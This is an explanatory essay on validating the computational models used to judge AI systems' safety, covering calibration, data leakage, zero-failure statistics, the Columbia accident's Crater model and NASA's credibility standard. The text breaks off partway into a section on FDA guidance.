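# Validating and documenting the models used to assess the safety of AI systems

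## What an assessment model is and what it means to validate one

An assessment model is a computational model used to forecast or judge how an AI system behaves. Developers, regulators and outside evaluators depend on these models because the behaviour they care about is often rare, dangerous or still in the future. A car maker cannot stage every near-collision on a real street, and an AI company has to decide whether to release a product before the public has used it. They can instead simulate the street, or fit a curve to past results to predict how next year's system will behave, and draw a conclusion about safety from the output.

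Errors in the model carry over to that conclusion. Suppose a driving simulator gives wet roads too much grip. A car that brakes too late for real wet roads will pass its simulated tests, and the sentence "the car avoided every collision in 10,000 simulated emergencies" will be true but nearly worthless as evidence of safety on those roads. Further testing in that simulator will not reveal the error, because every test relies on the same incorrect grip.

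The system under assessment is the AI system whose safety is in question, such as driving software or a chatbot. It is easy to confuse with the assessment model when that model is also an AI system. An AI judge, for example, is a language model that reads transcripts of another system's conversations and scores them for harm. The judge may be harmless itself and still score transcripts inaccurately. Other assessment models are not AI systems, such as a driving simulator, a curve fitted to past measurements of capability, or a risk calculation that combines probabilities for the steps leading to a harm, with experts supplying some of the numbers.

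Some models are physical simulations, whose structure comes from known laws, such as those of mechanics, with a few parameters that engineers measure or fit. Others are learned models, such as regression lines and neural networks, whose structure and parameters come mainly from fitting data. In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) call the first approach deductive and the second inductive, and they warn that the relationships a learned model picks up need not be causal. They write about machine learning for physical systems such as ice sheets, but the distinction also matters for AI assessment.

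### The vocabulary

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), which has its roots in the aftermath of the Columbia shuttle accident, contains definitions that apply to AI with little change. The few lines of code that compute a car's braking distance in a driving simulator are enough to illustrate them.

The specification states in writing what inputs that code should take, what equation it should apply, what output it should return and how accurate that output must be. Verification checks that the modellers built the code as specified and that it computes what it is meant to. For example, it should catch a programmer's mistake of supplying a speed in kilometres per hour where the equation needs metres per second. NASA divides verification into two checks. The first is that the program contains everything in the design and nothing more. The second is that it solves its equations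 without errors and to the accuracy its builders intended. Code that passes both checks can still give wrong results for real roads.

Validation measures how closely a model's output matches the real world for a given context of use. The context of use is the question the model is used to answer, the conditions under which it is used, and the weight its output carries in the decision. NASA grades that weight by the model's influence and the consequences of a wrong decision. A braking model that is good enough for ranking two brands of tyre may be useless for deciding how much distance a driverless lorry should keep. *Reproducible Validation and Replication Studies in Nanoscale Physics* (2020) treats validation as specific to one model and one intended use. It puts verification first because if a buggy program happens to agree with measurements, nobody can tell what the agreement means.

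Referent data are the real-world observations used to validate a model. NASA's term "referent" is broader and also includes theory, a similar system, or a more detailed simulation. Agreement with another simulation is weaker evidence than agreement with real-world observations, because both simulations can contain the same mistake.

The domain of validation is the range of conditions over which someone has compared the model with referent data. NASA's slightly stricter definition includes only the conditions under which the model compared favorably with those data. The model can still run and return numbers over a larger range of conditions, and its output may not show when it is outside the domain of validation.

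Calibration, which engineers also call tuning, means adjusting a model's parameters to fit data. A modeller cannot validate a model with the same data used to calibrate it, as the braking example will show. An accuracy estimate gives the size of the model's error and the uncertainty in that figure, for example "within 5% of the measured distance, give or take 2 points, on dry asphalt between 10 and 30 m/s". Credibility is the degree to which all of this evidence justifies relying on the model's result for its context of use.

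### Braking distance, predicted two ways

A car moving at speed *v* with constant deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). The formula follows from mechanics. The brakes must remove the car's kinetic energy, which grows with the square of its speed, and a constant force removes energy in proportion to distance. So doubling the speed quadruples the stopping distance. For firm braking on a dry road, we can assume *a* = 7 m/s².

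A modeller who knows no mechanics and has only two measurements, taken at 10 and 20 m/s, might draw a straight line through them. The line rises by 2.14 m for each extra metre per second and reaches 50 m at 30 m/s.

| Speed | Physical formula, dry road (*a* = 7 m/s²) | Straight line fitted to the first two dry stops | Physical formula, wet road (*a* = 4 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 7.1 m | 7.1 m | 12.5 m |
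| 20 m/s | 28.6 m | 28.6 m | 50.0 m |
| 30 m/s | 64.3 m | 50.0 m | 112.5 m |

At 30 m/s the line underestimates the stopping distance by 22%. A planner that used it would predict that the vehicle stops 10 m before an obstacle 60 m away, but the vehicle would hit the obstacle.

The line is quite a good model inside its range of 10 to 20 m/s. Its error there is never more than 1.8 m, and it overestimates the stopping distance, which is the safe direction. Outside that range it underestimates the distance. Below about 6.7 m/s it gives a negative distance, which is obviously wrong, but at 30 m/s it gives 50 m, which is too short and still looks reasonable.

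A different learned model, a parabola through the same two points and the origin, would have reproduced the formula exactly. But the two measurements fit the line and the parabola equally well, and the reason to prefer the parabola comes from the modeller's knowledge of mechanics.

On a wet road, *a* falls to 4 m/s², and the car needs 112.5 m to stop from 30 m/s. A simulator that still uses 7 m/s² returns 64.3 m, which is 43% too short and a larger error than the line's on a dry road. The equation is right, but its parameter is wrong because nobody compared it with stops on wet asphalt. Basing the model on physical law reduced the ways it could fail but did not rule out a wrong parameter.

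The example also shows why the data used to calibrate a model cannot also validate it. Someone who measures a single dry stop from 20 m/s can solve for *a*, get 7 m/s², and the formula will reproduce that stop exactly. It would do so even if the formula were wrong, because one adjustable parameter is enough to match one data point. Validation requires new measurements, such as a stop from 30 m/s to test the shape of the equation and a stop in the rain to test the value of *a*.

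### Error, variability and missing knowledge

Error is the gap between a model's output and the true value. Some of the scatter in a validation test, though, would remain even with a perfect model. If tyre temperature and road surface let the deceleration vary between 6.5 and 7.5 m/s² from one dry stop to the next, the stopping distance from 30 m/s varies between 60.0 and 69.2 m, and the model should output a spread rather than a single number. NASA uses the standard term aleatory uncertainty for this natural variability, which can be reduced only by changing the system or how it operates. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge. The grip of the wet road was uncertain only because no one had measured it, and an afternoon of test braking would have removed most of that uncertainty.

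Designers handle variability by leaving a margin, while missing knowledge calls for collecting data. When a report combines both in one error bar, readers cannot tell whether they need a margin or more data.

Missing knowledge can be uncertainty about a model's parameters or model discrepancy, which is the systematic difference between reality and the best output the model could give. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) summarises the framework in which the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan make this distinction. The formula had the wrong parameter value for the wet road, and changing 7 to 4 fixed it. The straight line has a discrepancy because no slope and intercept will make it follow a curve at all speeds. The formula has a discrepancy too, because it leaves out the distance a car covers before the brakes take effect. At 30 m/s, a delay of half a second adds 15 m.

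Referent data also contain errors. *Quantitative model validation techniques* (2012) divides the uncertainty in any observation into variation in the physical system and measurement error. If a model's predicted stopping distance differs from the measured one by 2 m, but the instrument is only accurate to within 3 m, the comparison provides little evidence about the model's accuracy. The same caution applies to human ratings of AI transcripts, because two careful raters may disagree.

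Learned models have further sources of error, which Jakeman and colleagues call sampling error and optimisation error. A different sample of training data would have produced a different model. A different random starting point might have done so too, since the usual procedure for fitting a neural network can settle on one of many imperfect solutions. A developer can measure both effects by refitting the model on other samples and with other random seeds, and can then report how much the results vary. Jakeman and colleagues recommend this as part of verification, which is harder for learned models. A programmer who solves a known equation on finer and finer grids can check that the error shrinks at the rate theory predicts, but many neural networks have no such known rate.

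Error is harder to estimate when a model predicts outside the domain in which it was validated. Modellers have made some progress with models that embed less reliable components in reliable physical equations. Jakeman and colleagues write that reliable methods for purely learned models still need significant research. This is a problem because people mostly build models to learn about conditions for which they have no data.

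### Held-out data and leakage

Modellers usually test a learned model on held-out data, which they set aside at the start, keep out of every step of model building, and use only once, at the end. In machine learning, "validation set" often means the data on which developers choose between versions of a model, and "test set" means the held-out data. In the engineering sense, choosing between versions is part of calibration rather than validation, because it helps to shape the model.

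A held-out test is narrower than validation. If the modeller with the straight line has a thousand dry stops between 10 and 20 m/s and sets aside two hundred at random, the line will pass with errors under 1.8 m plus noise, but at 30 m/s it will still be 14.3 m short. Cross-validation, which repeats the split many times and averages the results, has the same limit. Jakeman and colleagues describe it as an estimate of accuracy on data like the training data, and they reserve the word "validation" for judging whether the model is acceptable for its purpose.

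Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, says that test data should imitate the real application. If a model has to work in any laboratory, the test data should come from a different laboratory than the training data. If it forecasts a changing process, the test data should come later than the training data, by as long as the model will have to run without an update. Shuffling a time series randomly before splitting it into training and test data fails this requirement, because the model trains on days before and after the ones it has to predict.

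Camacho also asks for an error measure that fits the application, and his example matters for anyone who screens for rare harms. He simulates a classifier on 1,000 cases, of which 1% are positive, and it makes between 112 and 135 mistakes. A rule that labels every case negative makes only about ten, so it looks far better by that count even though it finds no positive cases. If a missed case counts a hundred times as much as a false alarm, the classifier does better than the rule.

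Leakage occurs when information that a model would not have in real use gets into its construction or its test. It nearly always makes performance look too good. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) sorts it into eight types. Four involve not keeping training and test data separate: having no test set, processing both sets together, choosing input variables using the test data, and leaving duplicates in both sets. A fifth is using an illegitimate input, as in a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for it. The other three arise when the test data do not represent the cases the claim is about, because they predate the training data, come from the same patients as the training data, or exclude the difficult cases.

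Kapoor and Narayanan's own case study was the prediction of civil wars, a field in which researchers believed that complex machine-learning models far outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. They re-examined the papers that claimed this advantage and found leakage in every one. In one paper, for instance, the researchers had filled in missing values for the training and test data together. When Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

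The 2022 paper counted 329 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. The journal version, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, revised the figure to 294. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. These counts include only errors that somebody looked for, so they don't establish an overall rate. Leakage is clearly not confined to careless research, though, since the civil-war papers appeared in top political science journals.

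Test data can leak into an assessment model in the same ways. A team has no test set if it adjusts an AI judge's instructions until the judge agrees with the human labels on 200 transcripts, and then reports the agreement on those same 200. A forecaster who picks the shape of a capability curve after seeing the newest data points has used them for calibration, even if the software never fitted a parameter to them.

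None of the errors in the civil-war papers was visible in the published text. Kapoor and Narayanan found them by working through the code and data. They propose that researchers fill in a "model info sheet" with explicit arguments that each type of leakage is absent. *reforms* (2023), a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, extends the idea to 32 items in eight modules.

### When the tests find no failure

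Safety tests often record no failures, such as collisions or harmful answers, but the true failure rate could still be above zero. A short calculation shows how high it could be. If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which for large *n* is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any failure rate above that value would produce a test with no failures less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95% upper limit.

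Doctors have used this rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credited it to Hanley and recommended it, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting series of operations without a death. The exact formula is better for smaller samples. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an AI evaluation procedure for false alarms, found none in 20 cases and reported an upper limit of 13.9%, where the rule would have given 15%. Lower limits require many more trials. By the exact formula in *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, 29 clean trials bring the limit below 10%, but 299 are needed for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

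Suppose a chatbot gives no harmful answer in 1,000 test conversations. The 95% upper confidence limit on the share of conversations with a harmful answer is then about 0.3%. If the public has a million conversations a day with the chatbot, the test result is compatible with up to about 3,000 harmful conversations a day.

Even that depends on the trials being independent, and in AI testing they often are not. If the 1,000 conversations consist of 20 scenarios repeated 50 times each, and the chatbot behaves the same way on every repeat, the evidence amounts to 20 trials and the limit is 13.9% instead of 0.3%. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results published by AI developers and found that the results counted different things. An OpenAI figure counted repeated attempts at one task, while an Anthropic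 figure counted tasks, with 30 attempts allowed on each. If a developer reports "0%" without the number of trials, a reader cannot compute a limit or rule out that a few failures were rounded down to zero. The paper deliberately looked for zeros, so it does not show how often developers report results this way.

The trials must also come from the conditions of real use. A thousand braking tests without a failure on dry asphalt put no limit on the failure rate in the rain. The failures must also be detected. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises readers of a zero count to ask how thorough the detection was. When an AI judge does the detecting, the safety claim depends on the judge's error rate. If the judge misses half of all harmful answers, the limit on the true rate doubles, from 3/*n* to 6/*n*.

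The method stops working for very rare harms. A system that fails once in 10,000 conversations will pass 1,000 tests without a failure about 90% of the time, and a system ten times safer will do so 99% of the time, so a result with no failures does little to tell them apart. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), which covers tests in which people or programs try to provoke harmful behaviour, states this as a theorem that no zero-harm result is informative evidence of safety below a certain true harm rate, which depends partly on how many tests are feasible. The harm rate itself depends on the scoring rule, since a stricter judge that flags borderline answers counts more events. Evidence about rarer harms has to come from another source, usually another assessment model, which also needs validating.

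### Four questions for every case

Developers of a physical simulation specify equations, among other things. For a learned model, they may specify little more than a purpose, a data source and a target accuracy, but without at least that much nobody can say whether the model failed.

Validating an assessment model means comparing its results with referent data that were not used to build it and that were collected under conditions close to those of the context of use.

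The error stated for an assessment model needs checking, because an average over easy cases is a poor guide to the model's error on hard ones, and a figure given without its uncertainty may rest on only a few observations.

Many of the 43 requirements in NASA's standard are to record something, such as a model's intended use, its assumptions, its domain of validation and every known defect. A requirement to record an activity is not always a requirement to carry it out. For instance, NASA requires the results of a technical review to be recorded only if a review took place. NASA also recommends listing the aspects of a model that nobody has validated, which may be the most useful part of the record for a decision-maker.

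## NASA's standard for models, and the Columbia accident behind it

The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers used a small computer model called Crater to estimate the damage. NASA later wrote its standard for models partly in response to the accident, and many of the standard's requirements are easiest to understand by looking at what went wrong with Crater.

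### What Crater was built to predict

Heat-resistant tiles covered the underside of the shuttle, and panels of another material, reinforced carbon-carbon, covered the front edges of the wings. Crater calculates how deep a piece of debris will penetrate a tile. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) prints its equation, which engineers adapted between 1979 and 1985 from a 1966 formula for damage by micrometeoroids. With slightly simplified symbols, it is

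*p* = 0.0195 · (*L*/*d*)^0.45 · *d* · *ρ*^0.27 · (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) · *τ*^(1/6))

Here *p* is the depth of the hole, and *L*, *d* and *ρ* are the length, diameter and density of the debris. *V* is the part of the debris's speed at right angles to the surface, and *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. *S* and *τ* are the strength and density of the tile.

Every input is a physical quantity, but nobody can derive this equation from mechanics as one can derive a stopping distance. The Board calls 0.0195 an empirical constant, and exponents such as 0.45 and 0.27 don't seem to come from a simple law either. Engineers had calibrated Crater with impact tests, so it was closer to a learned model than to a physical simulation.

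Those tests covered very little. Engineers dropped ice on tiles in 1978 and fired pieces of sprayed-on foam at them in 1979 and 1999. The largest projectile was 3 cubic inches, and the targets were single tiles rather than groups of tiles as on the shuttle. The engineers never tested larger debris because they did not believe it could hit the shuttle. Yet large pieces of foam had been coming off the tank since at least 1983. Three months before Columbia's last launch, Atlantis had lost a 240-cubic-inch piece from the same part of its tank, 80 times the volume of the largest test projectile.

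Boeing's analysts used film of Columbia's launch to make two estimates of the debris's size, 20 by 20 by 2 inches and 20 by 16 by 6 inches. The larger estimate is 640 times the volume of the largest test projectile. The Board's best estimate was 1,200 cubic inches, 400 times the projectile's volume.

| Input | Tested or applicable range | Columbia's foam |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | about 1,200 cubic inches |
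| Diameter | 0.4 to 2.0 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 pounds per cubic foot |
| Speed | up to 810 feet per second | about 700 feet per second |

The foam's proportions, density and speed were within range, but its size was not, and the equation can be applied to any size. With everything else equal, the predicted depth grows with *d*^0.55 · *L*^0.45, where *d* is diameter and *L* is length. The longest test cylinder was 3 inches long and 3/8 of an inch across, while the cylinder in the Columbia analysis was 20 inches long and 6 inches across. That difference in size increases the predicted depth about elevenfold. No test had shown whether a real tile behaves that way.

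### How engineers discounted the result

Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile's thickness. If the prediction was correct, the heat of re-entry could reach the shuttle's aluminium frame and burn through it.

The engineers did not take Crater's prediction literally, for two reasons. In the tests with small projectiles, Crater had predicted deeper holes than the real ones, so they regarded it as a "conservative" tool that overstates damage. The equation also leaves out the dense lower layer of each tile, which is much stronger than the fragile outer layer. They concluded that the foam had probably not gone through the tile.

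The argument about the dense layer was physically sensible, although nobody quantified it. The appeal to conservatism was weaker, because it assumed that Crater would err in the same direction for a projectile 400 times larger as it had for small ones. In the braking example, the straight line's error changed direction outside its range. The Board concluded that Crater's predictions were conservative within the validated limits, but that their precision outside those limits was unknown.

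It is still unknown whether Crater was right about the tiles, because the foam did its fatal damage elsewhere. The Board's statement, as reprinted by Spaceflight Now, gives the physical cause of the accident as a breach in the leading edge of the left wing. For the carbon panels there, engineers had a separate algorithm, similar to Crater and calibrated in 1984 with ice projectiles. It indicated that debris striking at more than 15 degrees would penetrate a panel. The team considered 15 possible strike locations and angles, and only one was on the leading edge, at 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, the engineers judged, without a calculation, that foam would not penetrate at angles up to 21 degrees.

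Both models had produced alarming results, but they had been used outside the conditions in which they were tested, and the engineers had no measured error for judging those results. They relied on their own judgement instead, when people around them already believed that foam was harmless. According to the Board, shuttle managers had said before any analysis began that the strike posed no safety issue.

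The managers also never received a full account of the assumptions and uncertainty in the analysis. The engineer who ran Crater had formal training but had used it only twice before, and he had reservations about applying it to this piece of foam. A more experienced group in California had performed or overseen such analyses until that month, but he did not consult them. In a finding also reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the Board concluded that NASA's tools for evaluating debris damage, including Crater, were inadequate.

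### What the standard asks for

In a 2004 report, NASA considered which lessons from the Columbia accident applied to the whole agency, and one of the actions in that report led to the standard. NASA issued an interim version in 2006, the first full version in July 2008 and the current one, NASA-STD-7009B, in March 2024. The standard applies to all kinds of models but is mandatory only where a programme or office formally adopts it. NASA highly recommends it for models that support critical decisions.

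A team first records the model's intended use. The record covers the parts of the real system that the model represents, the domain in which the team intends to validate it, and the decisions it will inform. Crater's most common use was to judge, on launch day, whether small pieces of ice falling from the tank would threaten the shuttle. A written record of that use would have shown how far the Columbia analysis departed from it.

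The team then assesses the model's criticality, for which NASA suggests a grid with five levels of consequence and five of influence. Influence is "controlling" if the model is the only information available, and "negligible" if decision-makers already have ample data from the real system. Six of the 25 combinations are red, and a model that falls in one of them is a clear candidate for the full set of requirements. If someone could die, the consequence is at the highest level, where any influence of moderate or above is red. Crater would have fallen there, since no one had images of the wing in orbit.

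The team next records the acceptance criteria for verification, validation, uncertainty and sensitivity (how strongly the output responds to changes in the inputs). NASA lets the programme set the numerical thresholds.

At the end of development, the team records the model's permissible uses. These depend on the intended use, the assumptions, the domains of verification and validation, and the limits of operation, which are the widest conditions under which the model still produces results. Crater, for example, returned a penetration depth for a 6-inch piece of foam although its applicable range stopped at 2 inches.

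Before each new application, the user compares the proposed use of the model with its permissible uses. The model can still be used outside these, or outside its domains of verification and validation, but the results must then carry a warning, which NASA calls a placard. In it, the user must state which limit was exceeded and by how much, and assess how this affects the results. A placard for Columbia could have warned that the debris had 400 times the volume of the largest piece tested and three times the upper limit for diameter, and that the size and direction of the error were unknown.

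When the team reports to decision-makers, it must give explicit warnings, each with at least a qualitative estimate of its effect, about any of eight problems:

- acceptance criteria that the model did not meet
- assumptions that the use violated
- limits that the use exceeded
- error and warning messages during the run
- an unfavourable comparison of the proposed use with the permissible ones
- difficulties in setting up or running the model
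- waived requirements
- known defects that remain open

If a team has no evidence about most of these points, NASA expects the team to warn about that too. The lack of any comment on an assumption therefore should not count as a sign that the assumption holds.

### Much of it is disclosure

Of NASA's 43 requirements, 28 require the team to record information. Three more require it to keep a plan, the data sets and supporting software, and guidance for users. Nine cover what it must report to decision-makers. The other three directly require action: the team must verify the model, validate it, and either stay within its permissible uses and tested domains or add the placard.

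As with technical reviews, a team must record the extent of any sensitivity analysis it performed, but it does not have to perform any. It must also report the uncertainty of the results as a number or a description in words, or state clearly that neither is available.

NASA requires teams to validate their models and to assess and report how good the validation was, but it sets no minimum grade. A programme may also drop requirements if the delegated Technical Authority, an official who approves such decisions, agrees. The same official is responsible for making sure that the acceptance criteria are appropriate, so how demanding the standard is in a given project depends a good deal on one person's judgement.

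Even an admission of "we do not know" would have been better than what managers heard in January 2003, which was that the damage was probably tolerable. Had the report followed the standard, they would also have learned that no test with debris of anything like this size supported the estimate. That would have strengthened the case for photographing the wing in orbit. Engineers and managers made three requests for such images, and the programme's leaders declined to pursue them.

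But disclosure works only if readers are willing to change their minds. NASA can require that managers receive a warning, but it can't require them to act on it. Managers who had ruled out a safety problem before the analysis might have read the placard and gone on as before.

### Eleven factors and five levels

A team summarises the evidence by assessing the model on eleven factors, five about its development and six about a particular use of it. Earlier versions of the standard combined the two groups. The 2024 version separates them because one team may build a model that another team uses years later.

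The factors are mandatory, but the scale from 0 to 4 is guidance, and programmes may relabel it. Level 0 always means insufficient evidence. The table summarises level 1, the lowest that requires evidence, and level 4, the highest.

| Factor | Level 1 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Development** | | |
| Data pedigree | Some data traceable through informal documents | All data traceable to the real system and acceptably accurate |
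| Verification | Informal checks with some documentation | Reliable checks of the whole model, with all errors within requirements |
| Validation | A sound conceptual model | Agreement with the real system over its full range |
| Technical review | Favourable informal review inside the organisation | Favourable independent review, with the evidence regraded and results reproduced |
| Process management | Informal processes | Controlled processes that the team measures and improves |
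| **Use** | | |
| Use assessment | Right kind of model, but a first use or a large departure from earlier ones | Inside the domain of validation and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| Input pedigree | Some inputs traceable through informal documents | All inputs traceable to the real system and acceptably accurate |
| Uncertainty | Sources identified and described in words | Statistical analysis of the output, including all known sources |
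| Robustness | Sensitivity guessed from similar problems | Sensitivity measured for most inputs and combinations of many of them |
| Technical review | As for development | As for development |
| Process management | As for development | As for development |

A model reaches a level only if it meets every condition for that level. NASA also advises against combining the grades or comparing one factor's grade with another's. If the grades were averaged, careful paperwork could make up for missing validation.

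The levels for validation matter most here, and each one combines three conditions.

| Validation level | What the results must agree with | How the comparison points cover the system's range of operation | Which outputs must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Measurements on the real system in its operating environment | They "completely span" it | All |
| 3 | Measurements on the real system in a representative environment | They "significantly span" it | All important ones |
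| 2 | Measurements from a representative system | They lie within it | At least some important ones |
| 1 | No measurements needed, but the problem is clear and the conceptual model addresses it correctly | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Not applicable | Not applicable |

At levels 2 to 4, a team may compare its model with a more detailed simulation instead of measurements, provided that the simulation has reached the same level. A team must also satisfy level 1 before it can claim a higher level, so a model that matches some measurements but is based on a mistaken idea of the system stays at level 0.

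The results must "compare favorably" with the measurements, and the programme defines what that means in its acceptance criteria. NASA requires only that the uncertainty intervals around the two averages overlap to some degree. This minimum is low, and an imprecise model meets it more easily than a precise one. If a model predicts a stopping distance of 60 m give or take 20 m, its interval overlaps that of a measurement of 75 m give or take 1 m. A prediction of 73 m give or take 0.5 m does not, although it is much closer to the measured distance.

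### Grading Crater

NASA's standard did not exist in 2003, but applying it to the Columbia analysis shows how its grades work. The grades below are based on an interpretation of the published evidence, and another grader could choose one level higher or lower.

Crater earns at most a 2 for validation. Single tiles in a laboratory are a representative system, and the test points lie within the range of operation because small debris does hit shuttles. A strict grader might refuse even a 2, since Crater consistently predicted more damage than the tests showed and its results may not have met the minimum for a favourable comparison. The model also omits the dense layer, which casts doubt on its conceptual basis. A 2 is still defensible because of a weakness in the scale. Level 2 does not require test points near the conditions of the current question, so a cluster of tests in one part of the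 range is enough.

Crater's problem becomes obvious in the use assessment. Level 4 requires a use inside the domain of validation, and level 2 allows no more than moderate differences from earlier uses. Crater had never been used during a flight before, and the debris had hundreds of times the volume of anything in the tests. It could therefore score at most a 1, which still requires the model's omissions to be acceptable for the proposed use. The engineers themselves cited the dense layer as a reason to distrust the result, so a 0 would be just as reasonable.

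The analysis scores 1 on uncertainty. The team knew that the size of the debris and the place of impact were uncertain, and it tried two sizes, but it had no estimate of how large the error in the predicted depth might be. To reach level 2, the team would have had to quantify most sources of uncertainty and consider how they affected the output.

The strangest grade is for robustness, which measures how well the team knows how sensitive its results are to the inputs. Crater is a single equation, so anyone can work out from the exponents that doubling the diameter at a fixed length makes the predicted hole 46% deeper. An afternoon of such calculations could support a claim to level 3 or 4. Even if nobody had tested the formula at the relevant size, a team could earn its best grade for these calculations, which tell it nothing about how real tiles behave.

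### Do process grades measure accuracy?

The robustness grade points to a general objection, which is that most of the eleven factors describe how people built, checked and managed a model, while a user wants to know how wrong its answer is likely to be. Good documentation and review don't guarantee accuracy, and the parabola through two braking measurements was accurate despite being informal.

NASA concedes part of this, holding that nobody can assess credibility directly, only factors that contribute to it. It chose these eleven because it judged each to be among the most important, and because they are largely independent of one another and a grader can assess them objectively. But NASA cites no data in the standard showing that models with higher grades make smaller errors. Someone could test the grading system against records of past grades and later outcomes, just as NASA asks teams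 to test their models.

The objection applies to some factors more than others. Validation compares the model's results directly with measurements, and the higher levels of the uncertainty factor require a numerical error estimate. The four factors for reviews and process management are much less directly related to accuracy. They matter mainly because they make it more likely that someone finds a mistake, such as the wrong units in a program.

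NASA also has a practical reason for looking at process. According to the handbook that accompanies the standard (NASA, 2026), commercial aviation can rely less on models because it can fly many hours of tests. NASA often builds one-of-a-kind systems and can test them only a little in their real environment. When nobody can measure a model's error in the conditions that matter, a decision-maker still needs some basis for deciding how much to trust it. From a score of 1 for use assessment, a decision-maker could learn that the errors observed in earlier tests are a poor guide to Crater's error, though not how large that error is.

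How strongly this argument applies to AI assessment models depends on the question. A company that uses an AI judge to find harmful answers can often have people label a few thousand transcripts and measure how often the judge is wrong. A good process grade does not replace such data when they can be collected. But a company that wants to predict a rare harm, or the behaviour of a system it has not yet built, is in much the same position as NASA.

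### What the standard means for learned models

The handbook contains suggestions for meeting the standard's requirements but no requirements of its own. Its 2026 revision added guidance on applying the standard to AI models. The handbook lists regression models fitted to empirical data among the many kinds of model that a general standard has to cover. Learned models therefore come under the same 43 requirements as physical simulations, although the requirements affect them differently.

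The largest difference is in the data. NASA counts any data that go into a model as part of the model, and the handbook applies the data pedigree factor to data added at any stage of development. The braking formula would need a record of how someone measured the car's deceleration, while a neural network would need records for its whole training set. Level 2 requires that the team can trace most of the data to formal documents and has at least estimated the uncertainties in all the data, and level 3 requires that all the data be known. A developer who trained a model on text from across the internet would find either level hard to reach.

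The handbook also defines surrogate models, which are fitted to data to approximate the relationship between inputs and outputs. Engineers often train them on the output of a slower simulation. In the Columbia case, the Board noted that detailed structural codes could handle a wider range of debris than Crater, but NASA and Boeing had not approved them because comparing them with test data takes time. Suppose NASA had trained a neural network on the output of such a code to get an answer within minutes during a flight. The network would still be a model supporting a critical decision, and it would have the same place in the criticality grid as the slower code, because that place does not depend on how a model is built.

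The surrogate would also need its own validation. If its developers compare it only with the slow code, it cannot reach a higher validation level than the code has. Its total error would combine the code's error with its error in imitating the code, and comparing the two models measures only the imitation error. Elsewhere, the handbook calls for teams to document and test the connections between linked models, which helps with mistakes in passing data but not with an error that both models share.

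The standard's 43 requirements do not include a rule that validation data must be independent of the data used for calibration, which matters a great deal for learned models. That safeguard has to come from the acceptance criteria, reviewers or guidance for the particular type of model. NASA does recommend that teams record which data sets they used for validation, and a reviewer with that record could at least check for overlap with the training data.

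Many AI assessment models depend on a component from another company. A team might build an AI judge by writing instructions for a commercial language model. When a team builds a model with off-the-shelf simulation software, NASA asks graders to consider both the software package and the team's model, and it remarks that the package sometimes gets too little attention. By the same rule, grades for an AI judge should cover both the language model and the team's instructions.

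This is difficult when the supplier keeps its training data secret. Even level 1 for data pedigree requires the team to know the sources of all significant data, so the language model would get a 0. The team can still validate the judge by comparing its scores with human labels. However, it cannot rule out leakage, where the transcripts or labels were in the training data. Using transcripts written after the supplier finished training would avoid most of that risk.

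General-purpose chatbots fit the framework badly for another reason. NASA defines a model as a description or representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process. An AI judge has a reasonably clear role under this definition, since it stands in for human raters who apply a given rule, and their ratings can serve as referent data. A chatbot that answers whatever people ask doesn't represent anything in particular. It has no single intended use and no obvious set of measurements to compare it with. If an engineer asked one to estimate the depth of a hole in a tile for a damage report, the team would have to write down an intended use and a domain of validation for that question, and test the chatbot within that domain, before they could use the standard to judge how far to rely on the answer.

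## The FDA's separate rules for physical and learned models

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has written separate guidance for physical simulations and learned models, whereas NASA applies one standard to both. *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023) is final guidance on physical simulations. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft guidance on AI models that companies use to support claims about drugs.

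Both documents concern evidence about medical products, not the safety of AI systems in general. They are relevant here because they set a standard for models used as evidence. The FDA wrote both, so comparing them shows how its demands change when a model is learned from data instead of derived from physical laws.

Both documents borrow from V&V 40, a verification and validation standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for physics-based models of medical devices.

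### How V&V 40 sets the burden of proof

A developer who follows V&V 40 first states a question of interest, the specific question the model will help answer. Pras Pathmanathan, a senior scientist at the FDA, said in the agency's 2024 webinar on the guidance that this question should be about the real world, not about the model, and that "Is the device safe?" is too broad. A better question is whether a metal implant will resist cracking under the worst repeated loads expected.

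The developer then describes the context of use: what the model simulates, how its output will help answer the question, and what other evidence will be available, such as laboratory, animal or clinical tests.

The third step is to assess model risk, the possibility that relying on the model leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. Model risk combines model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight given to the model's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the harm that could follow from a wrong decision. It depends only on the question, so assessors can rate it without knowing anything about the model.

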